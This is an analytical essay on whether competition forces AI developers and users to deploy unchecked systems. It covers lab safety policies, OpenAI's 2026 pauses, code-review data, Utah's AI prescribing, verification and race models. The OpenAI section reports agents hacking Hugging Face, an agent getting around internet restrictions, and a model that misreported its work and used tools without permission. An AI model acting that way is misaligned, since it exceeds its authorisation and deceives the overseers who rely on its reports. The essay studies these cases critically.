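Another part of the defence is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Once Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it had to provide expensive safeguards or stop. Williams and Freund call this a perverse incentive, because the company had to judge whether the model had crossed the threshold and would bear the burden if it had. The company would then tend to treat an ambiguous result as below the threshold, and outsiders would underestimate the risk.

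On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced such a judgement about its new model, Claude Opus 4.6. It said the model had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold. The remaining threshold covered models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

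That sequence would be consistent with a company avoiding a conclusion that required a large sacrifice. There is also evidence against this reading. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the policy didn't require one, and in 2025 it had adopted the Level 3 safeguards without being sure that its models needed them. But both steps were small sacrifices compared with a pause, so they don't show what Anthropic would have done when the right conclusion required a large one.

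Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and ended with a more favourable one. They think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also think that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a published report admitting high risk but justifying deployment would cause much less alarm. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the escape clause had made the promise conditional. They compare three options: keeping the promise and falling behind, keeping it and using the escape clause, or dropping it openly and publishing more about the risks. They prefer the third because it is honest about what the company will do.

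Williams and Freund also say that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability. They expect such promises to burden the company relatively little, so competition can't explain why Anthropic left them out. They also worry that other companies, many of which copied the original policy, will weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. In that case, Anthropic would have helped to bring about the carelessness it forecast in its rivals.

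### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had given itself a similar way out ten months earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its safeguard requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Those requirements depend on two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes to severe harm, also needs safeguards during development.

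OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably more protective than the rival's.

The first two conditions would make it hard for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards quietly. The third is easier to meet than it sounds, because the baseline is a world in which the rival's dangerous system is already available. Suppose that system has raised the yearly chance of some disaster from 1% to 5%, and OpenAI's weaker safeguards would raise it to 5.2%. OpenAI could call the second increase small. Several companies could reason this way in turn, each adding a little more risk. The fourth condition limits how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards, but that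 limit depends on what the least careful company does.

The clause shows that OpenAI wanted the freedom to respond to competition, but it doesn't show that OpenAI needed to use that freedom. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is more informative, because this time the company gave something up.

### The models OpenAI held back

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's slower pace to this incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra on August 7 until it could meet stricter security requirements.

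On September 28, OpenAI abandoned its plan to launch another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, and it confirmed this publicly (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the original Wall Street Journal story, reports the reasons given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

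The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, which is what customers want from an agent. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for software developers as customers, but the day before its annual developer conference, it decided not to release the model. If competition always decided such questions, OpenAI would have released it.

| What OpenAI stopped in 2026 | How long, as far as is known |
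|---|---|
| Part of the training of models meant for deployment | Two weeks |
| Internal work on Astra | From August 7 until after August 18; GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September |
| Its largest planned training run | Still on hold on August 18 |
| Training of its most capable models, after an agent got around internet restrictions | Began in the week or so before September 28; still paused then |
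| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the planned launch |

Most of these were delays. The two-week pause described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* applied to reinforcement learning. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that GPT-6 Astra came out in early or mid-September and that two more GPT-6 models followed within weeks. The interruption to Astra therefore lasted less than two months, which is shorter than the three to six months Christiano had expected in 2022 for significant but subtle warning signs.

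The cancelled launch comes closer to a refusal, but OpenAI held back only one model, not the whole line. According to Mint, OpenAI planned to work instead on the safety of future models it expected to be even more capable. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. It added that the company's new requirements, including stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, slow down its releases.

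A delay can still count as a refusal if only evidence of safety can end it. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, came close to promising this for the work OpenAI paused in August. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, she says the work would stay stopped for as long as it took to meet the new requirements. But OpenAI wrote those requirements and decides whether it has met them, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a pause ended because the system became safe or because waiting became too expensive.

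OpenAI had other reasons to hold back besides safety. A model that misreports what it has done is a poor product, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so it probably lost fewer customers by skipping a version than it would have with no new model at all. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* also reports that OpenAI's chief executive had endorsed Anthropic's call for a slower pace earlier that month. A company loses less by waiting when its main rival has publicly favoured waiting. The August pause is better evidence on this point because it came before Anthropic's call, but OpenAI had just had a serious security failure and needed to repair its systems anyway.

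*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) relays OpenAI's view that pausing hurt it competitively and that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI's new monitoring also uses about 20% of its computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI accepted these drawbacks and kept operating, so a leading company can withstand at least some weeks of abstaining, though nobody has tested whether it could withstand a year.

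Karnofsky doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. OpenAI's policy contributed to the August pause, since the possible Critical rating was one of the two stated reasons for it. But the pause was short, and OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the policy.

Unlike a superhuman system, GPT-6.1 Astra had faults that OpenAI could identify. Researchers tested it and found that it was worse than an earlier model. If people couldn't judge a model's work, the same tests might give no reason to cancel it, and managers would be weighing known revenue against a danger they could not measure. OpenAI's decision shows that a company can turn down a profitable model that fails its tests, but it would be harder to turn down one that passes tests nobody fully trusts.

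A company that cancels a model's public launch can still use the model internally. According to Mint, OpenAI decided not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra publicly, but many of the known security incidents involved internal models. Withholding a model from customers can therefore leave much of the risk in place.

### Restricting who may use a model

A company can also offer a model to a limited group of customers. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it might give vetted users access to abilities too dangerous for general release, such as biology that could help with cancer research but also with weapons. The 2026 policy lets trusted users bypass some filters that apply to everyone else.

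Restricted access weakens the claim that a company must sell its best model to everyone who will pay, because the company gives up sales to the excluded customers, at least for a time. But restricted access is still a form of deployment, and a company may find it easy to accept, since the selected users can include large organisations that pay well and report faults before a wider launch. The company can also loosen the restrictions later. According to a Business Today headline, OpenAI did so for cybersecurity researchers with a model called GPT-5.6-cyber.

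These limits mainly address misuse. Vetting can keep a weapon-maker away from a model, but it doesn't help an honest customer check the model's work. If an approved hospital can't tell whether a superhuman system's treatment plan is sound, it has the same problem as one that bought the system on the open market. So even a strict access programme is not an example of a company refusing to deploy work that people cannot check.

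### Unable to stop or unwilling

Companies have financial reasons to release models, but not all of these reasons make a release necessary. A company would like future revenue, but the bills it has already agreed to pay are closer to a constraint, because they fall due whether or not it releases anything. A planned share offering lies between the two. Investors pay more for a growing company, so delaying a release just before the offering is expensive, but the company can usually postpone the offering too.

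Suppose a developer takes in $2 billion a month, spends $2.5 billion and has $12 billion in the bank. Holding back its newest model for three months would cost it a quarter of its revenue, or $0.5 billion a month. It would end the delay with $9 billion instead of $10.5 billion. Its directors would dislike that, but the company could afford it.

Suppose the same developer had signed contracts for computing power that add $2 billion a month to its spending, because it expected to grow quickly. It would then lose $2.5 billion a month even without a delay, and its money would last less than five months. With the delay, it would have $3 billion left after three months, enough for one more month at the same rate. This company might fail if it waited, unless investors rescued it. But it would have put itself in that position by signing the contracts when it could have chosen to grow more slowly.

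In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. The promise was important because it dealt with the financial pressure to continue before that pressure arose. The 2026 policy contains no such promise. A company that drops it can later say truthfully that it can't afford to stop, even though its own plans partly caused the shortage of money.

Some critics of version 3.0 saw a simpler motive, pointing out that Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares to the public. This conflict of interest is a reason to examine Anthropic's argument more carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument. To make their case, the critics would need an example of Anthropic choosing the more profitable option when its argument supported a different one.

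Anthropic has promised to delay if it has a clear lead, although this would cost it revenue when it had the most valuable product in the industry. Keeping the promise would suggest that competition is the real reason for its haste the rest of the time, while finding reasons to release anyway would suggest that its desire to proceed matters more. This test may never happen, because Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence of its lead is clear, and it can lose the lead while it is deciding.

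AI companies usually answer that if they left the race, less careful rivals would take the lead. This is a claim about what would be best for the world, and a company that acts on it is making a choice. The answer can still be right, but that depends on how careful the company remains while it competes.

Suppose that the harm a system causes grows with its use, and that careless developers cause three units of harm per unit of use. A careful company causes one unit and serves a third of the market. Average harm is then about 2.3 units, compared with 3 if the company had left and careless rivals had taken its customers. If the company drops safeguards to keep up and causes 2.5 units, the average rises to about 2.8, and most of the benefit of its staying is gone. If its presence also makes the others rush and cause 3.3 units instead of 3, the average is slightly above 3, so the world would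 have been a little safer if the company had left.

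## Do the users of AI drop human review under economic pressure?

When a developer releases a coding agent, its customers decide whether anyone reads the code the agent writes before it runs. A bank can buy the strongest model and still have an engineer check every change, so its reasons for dropping review are separate from the developer's reasons for releasing the model. Most of the evidence on whether users drop review comes from software, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record who wrote and approved each change.

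### Code is cheaper to write but not to read

Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague reads before merging it into the program. AI agents can now write the edits, the tests and the description. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes a change easier to produce but not necessarily easier to review. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on what would follow if AI sped up research, says more generally that speeding up some processes is like slowing down the rest, and that human thinking and learning are hard to speed up.

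Suppose a team produces 100 changes a week, each takes an hour to read, and the team sets aside 100 hours to read them. AI then triples output to 300 changes while the reading hours stay the same. The reviewers can read a third of the changes properly or give each one 20 minutes. If they still spend an hour on every change, the queue grows by 200 changes a week. After ten weeks it holds 2,000 changes, or 20 weeks of reading. A rival that merges the same output unread ships three times as much.

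The team could also pay for 200 more hours of reading. Let *c* be the cost of reading one change, including the cost of the delay. Let *p* be the chance that reading it prevents a serious failure, and *L* the loss the firm would bear from that failure. Reading the change pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*

If *c* is $100 and *p* is 1%, reading saves money only when a failure would cost the firm more than $10,000. A misplaced button on a web page would cost far less than that, and a leak of bank records would cost far more. Competition raises *c*, because delay gives rivals time to win customers. But a firm with no rivals would also skip reviews that cost more than they save. Any firm may also ignore losses that fall on other people, unless customers or courts make it pay.

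### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers through 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

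Some of the increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after taking up the tools, against a baseline of colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%.

| | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
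| Developers who review | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The volume of changes at the company tripled, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. People therefore reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers also seem to have read less closely. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. Near the end of the study, the company began to let some changes through on an AI's approval.

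The argument that competition forced the company to do this is weak. An executive chose the target, which counted merged changes whether or not anyone had read them. The company also had money to spend. By April 2026 it was paying an average of $856 a month for one AI tool for each developer who wrote code. If an engineer's hour costs $100, that would have bought about 12 minutes of reading for each of the developer's 44 changes. But engineers who know the code are harder to get than software, so money alone would not have solved the problem quickly.

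The company showed no visible harm by the end of the study. It did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain.

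### Other teams

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) found worse results among 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the quarters of highest use, the median time in review was 441.5% higher, bugs per developer were 54% higher, and teams merged 31.3% more changes that neither a person nor an AI had reviewed.

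The comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed over the two years. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Faros reports that incidents, such as outages, rose by 242.7% per merged change but by only 57.9% per month. Since developers were merging more changes, monthly incidents should have risen faster than incidents per change. Faros may have measured the two on different teams, but the larger figure deserves little weight until someone explains the discrepancy.

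Public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, give a more mixed result. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests (proposed code changes) in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' changes went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the people's. Counting only reviews in which a person took part, the rates are almost the same, at about 30% and 31%. People did comment differently on the agents' changes, since about a quarter of those comments were instructions to an AI.

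Human review of AI-written code can increase. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that in mid-2025, public projects merged over half of their accepted agent-written changes with no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to 14%, the usual rate for human-written code. However, for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

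Volunteers who run public projects have no sales targets, so they lose less than a company does by turning code away. Some have set conditions for accepting AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, of which 118 had rules about AI, and 74% of those rules required human involvement. Their own survey asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they handle AI-written changes. Most did not reject such changes outright, but wanted them to be limited in scope, properly tested and backed by a person who would take responsibility for them.

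A team that lets review lapse may find it hard to resume. Agarwal and colleagues developed a theory from blog posts and forum threads that overloaded reviewers read less carefully, learn less about the program, and so become worse at reviewing it. The theory is untested and rests on what programmers write in public, which is often opinion. If it is right, each 20-minute review in the example above would gradually become worth less than a third of an hour-long one.

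### Firms that think human review is not worth having

A firm may also drop human review because it thinks the review does little good. In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus (2026) argues that people already approve AI-written code because it looks right and real scrutiny would take too long, so compulsory review delays the work and only makes it look safe. Monperrus would have independent AI agents check routine changes, while people would still approve high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

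In the inequality, an AI reviewer lowers *p* because it has already caught some of the errors a person would have found. Good AI authors also lower *p*. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests by five AI agents with similar ones by people, using a total of 37,623 from December 2024 to July 2025. Projects reversed 6.1% of the pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for people's. But quality differed between vendors, so a firm can't assume that its own agent does as well.

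There is less evidence that AI reviewers can replace people. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 45% of the agent-written changes that only an AI had reviewed, and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. This may simply be because people spent their time reviewing the changes they wanted. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. To reduce this risk, Monperrus suggests using several different models and requiring them to agree.

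### Slow adoption where mistakes are expensive

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread over decades. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that unreliable systems, liability and regulation slow adoption most where errors have serious consequences. In those fields *L* is large, so even a firm that cares only about money would do better to keep human review.

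The software evidence partly supports them. The company that He and colleagues studied gave its engineers unlimited AI tools and still needed ten months to double its output. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Among the teams Faros tracked, agents working without a person's prompting opened fewer than 1% of pull requests. But the share of code written by AI at the first company rose quickly, from almost none to about 90% in little more than a year.

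Regulation slows adoption only as long as governments keep the rules in place. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation, and expects AI to overload that system with new drugs. Amodei wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments, but wants compulsory outside testing for AI models themselves and a government power to block their release.

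Utah has already relaxed a rule of this kind for prescriptions. In December 2025 it let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew them for patients with chronic conditions. The pilot covered 190 common drugs but not painkillers, injectables or ADHD drugs, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), and a human doctor still had to write the first prescription. On October 5, 2026, another company, Nolla Health, began using AI to issue new prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) sets out how review loosens as the number of patients grows:

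| Patients | What a physician reviews |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, in weekly batches after it has gone out |
| All later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

Much about the pilot fits the slow-adoption account. It covers only adults with mild to moderate acne and only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that Nolla must report patient harm within 24 hours and tell the state how often its AI agrees with the reviewing physicians. Doctors' objections also had some effect. The state's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it about Doctronic, and Utah then removed two drugs from that pilot. Nolla met with the board before getting permission to start.

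Utah took only ten months to go from letting AI renew prescriptions to letting it write new ones, by setting aside its own law that a licensed person must prescribe. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, explained the pilot by citing a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. Economic pressure therefore affected the regulator as well as the company. Still, Utah could have refused, since no company could legally have offered the service there without its permission.

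The review schedule also limits what the state can learn. Suppose the AI makes a serious error for one patient in 1,000. The first 500 patients would probably include no such error, and the next 10,000 would include about ten. A 10% sample of those 10,000 would miss all ten errors about a third of the time. Spot checks can reveal common faults but protect few patients from rare ones.

Liability could make up for some of this. Drug Topics (2026) reports that Doctronic has accepted that the company and its physicians are liable for problems its AI prescribing creates. That gives the company a reason to check more prescriptions than the state requires, at least if patients notice the errors and pursue claims.

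### Proof instead of reading

Formal verification is a way to check code without reading it. Someone states in mathematical language what a program must or must not do, and a computer checks a proof that the program complies for every input the statement covers. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. A nonsensical proof does no harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the AI has to try again.

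In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced the results of a large trial. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news story, describes the method. The team started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it fails. Such tests cannot try every input, because even a 16-byte input has more than 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, which would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years to test at a billion a second.

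Claude turned the fuzz tests into precise specifications. It then wrote proofs that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not fail under stated conditions, and a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. The proofs apply to the compiled code, the instructions the processor runs, so they also rule out relevant errors introduced by the compiler.

The work uncovered bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. In another, a counter could drop below its minimum and make a decompression program write outside its permitted range, much like the flaw in the codebase example. Claude fixed bugs it found and proved the corrected versions.

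The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on one family of processors (RISC-V), in a simulated version of the Linux operating system. They also cover only the properties in the specification, so a proof that a payroll program never writes outside its memory does not show that it pays people the right amount.

Someone also has to check that the specification matches what people wanted. Anthropic faced this problem with FlashProve, a prototype that produces a mathematical proof that a particular AI model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that the system exists as a paper, a formal protocol and running code, and that its makers do not promise that the three agree. A person has to review the formal statements by hand.

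Proof lowers *c* when a good specification exists, because people can read that short statement instead of a long program. This works well for preventing crashes, since programmers broadly agree on what a crash is. Nobody has a comparable definition of a sound business strategy or the best treatment for a patient, so proof helps little with many of the tasks people would most want to give a superhuman system.

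### Where buyers and regulators still choose

The pressure to drop review is strongest in routine software, where errors are usually easy to reverse and managers can count changes more easily than judge them. It can also be strong where errors are expensive, if somebody else pays for them. For example, a failure might do $1 million of harm to customers, of which the firm would pay $5,000. If reviewing a change has a 1% chance of preventing that failure, the review is worth $10,000 to everyone combined but only $50 to the firm. If the review costs $100, the firm would skip it. A law or contract that made the firm pay for the full harm would reverse that decision, even if its rivals and technology stayed the same.

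Buyers can ask for human review of code that handles payments or passwords, and pay for it. Executives decide what to measure, and He and colleagues advise them to set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. Regulators decide where a named person must approve the work. The studies suggest that human review will probably decline in some kinds of software work, but they do not show that any individual firm was forced to give it up, and none identifies a firm that failed because it kept human review.

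All these figures come from work that people could still judge if they took the time. With a superhuman system, an unaided reviewer would catch fewer errors. If *p* fell from 1% to 0.01%, a $100 review would pay for itself only when a failure would cost the firm more than $1 million. A hospital or bank might then drop human review even for serious decisions. Tougher liability would do little to preserve unaided review, because a firm has no reason to pay for checks that don't work. The firm would have more reason to buy better tools for its reviewers, or to keep using a weaker system whose work they can judge.

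## Could everyone decline together?

Even if no single company can keep unchecked AI systems off the market, deployment is collectively forced only if a joint effort would fail too. People who think it would fail usually argue that everyone would be better off if nobody raced, but each does better by racing whatever the others do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this is true.

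### Two games

Suppose two developers each decide whether to race towards a superhuman system or hold back. The table gives one developer's payoffs in two versions of the game. The rival faces the same choice with the same payoffs.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back (both games) | 3 | 0 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| Race (stag hunt) | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both developers therefore race, and each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that was certain its rival would hold back would still race.

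The stag hunt differs in one number. Racing alone pays only 2, because the winner also bears the danger of what it has built. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back pays 3*p* on average, and racing pays 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when

3*p* > 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* > 50%

Each developer now wants to do what the other does, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable. This situation is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, and who each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others.

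Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the developers are not collectively forced to deploy, because they could agree to penalize racing. A penalty of more than 1 would be enough, since racing would then yield less than 3 against a rival that holds back and less than 0 against one that races. If inspectors catch only one cheat in five, the penalty has to be more than 5. A court can impose the penalty on companies in one country but not on a great power, whose rival can instead threaten to start racing too. If the game repeats and cheating is discovered after one round, a cheat gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round. The threat then works if each side values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. If cheating stays hidden for two rounds, each side has to value the next round at least about 58% as much.

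All this assumes there will be later rounds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that being months behind in AI could mean being left behind permanently. If so, a state that broke an agreement might win before anyone could retaliate, and the threat of later punishment would not deter it.

### Beliefs about danger

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes Aschenbrenner's argument and replies that a big enough danger changes the game. Let *G* be the gain from winning the race safely, *D* the harm from a disaster, and *q* the chance that whoever builds the system causes one. If nobody builds it, nothing changes. A developer whose rival is holding back will prefer to hold back too when

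*q* × *D* > (1 − *q*) × *G*

If a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, *q* has to be more than 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if a disaster would be nine times as bad, and to 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. Estimates this high are not unusual in the industry. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more.

The harm from losing to a rival does not appear in this formula, and the essay concludes that fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but fear of losing still makes agreement harder because it raises the confidence that each side needs in the other. Suppose that a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that each side has an even chance if both race:

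| Chance that the winner causes a disaster | How sure a developer must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 11% | 90% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |

If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the figure for a 15% risk would rise from 63% to 77%. So the parties need almost perfect ways to check on each other when the danger only just justifies an agreement, but can manage with weaker ones when the danger is greater.

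Both sides also have to believe in the danger. If one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 2%, the more optimistic side will race even if it is sure its rival has stopped. Evidence about the danger can therefore help an agreement as much as diplomacy can, if it persuades the optimists.

Verification makes it possible to punish cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, and in a stag hunt it reassures each side that it is not holding back alone. In both cases, the inspectors must be independent. Karpf argues that outside evaluators who work inside an AI company will either end up taking jobs there or be outmatched by better-paid staff. He points out that banks accept resident supervisors because governments require them to and can fine them.

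In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude that the race is a stag hunt, using the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the system. A state that puts its own survival first should therefore prefer to cooperate if it can trust the other side. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have modelled the race both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a game in which cooperation is possible. Abraham, Kavner and Moon start from the more pessimistic model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, while Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that dangers which accumulate during a race could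 create conditions for cooperation.

### Models of a race

The small games leave out how far ahead each side is and how cautious it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that includes both. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

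A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team gets 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that all *n* teams choose the same level of safety. A team that then cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the cut gains it *εse*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and the extra risk of disaster in that case costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

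*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. A few cases show how the chance of disaster varies:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
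|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is more dangerous when there is more enmity between the teams, and usually when there are more teams. It is safer when *μ* is large, because skill then decides the winner and a team gains little by skipping precautions. Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know about each other's progress, because a leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions it would otherwise have kept.

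The model has a basic limitation as a test of collective forcing, because some team always builds the AI. The teams can choose to be careful, but they cannot all decline to build it. They also choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. With full enmity, a team considers a disaster no worse than a rival's success, so in that case the model leaves out the belief that produced the stag hunt.

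*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that last restriction. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while a pausing state that wins never does. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both sides lose *C*, which can be much greater than 1. The model also includes the gap between the two states' capabilities and an uncertainty, *σ*, about what it takes to win.

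The results depend on how *C* compares with two thresholds. Above the lower threshold, a state will pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it will pause even if its rival races. For two equally capable states the thresholds are roughly as follows:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
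| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

Both states race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one. Between the thresholds they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. When one state is well ahead, the result can also be what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. An agreement between unequal states therefore has to give the trailing state a reason to stay behind.

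The thresholds look low, since many people would say that losing control of a superintelligence is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But the result is weaker than the word "pause" suggests. In the formulas, if both states pause, one still wins, with a perfectly safe superintelligence. A state that pauses alone loses some speed relative to its rival, but two states that both pause give up nothing between them. So the model compares reckless development with careful development. Like the earlier model, it doesn't test whether everyone would forgo the technology. It also has only two players, who move once, and omits how either could verify the other's pause.

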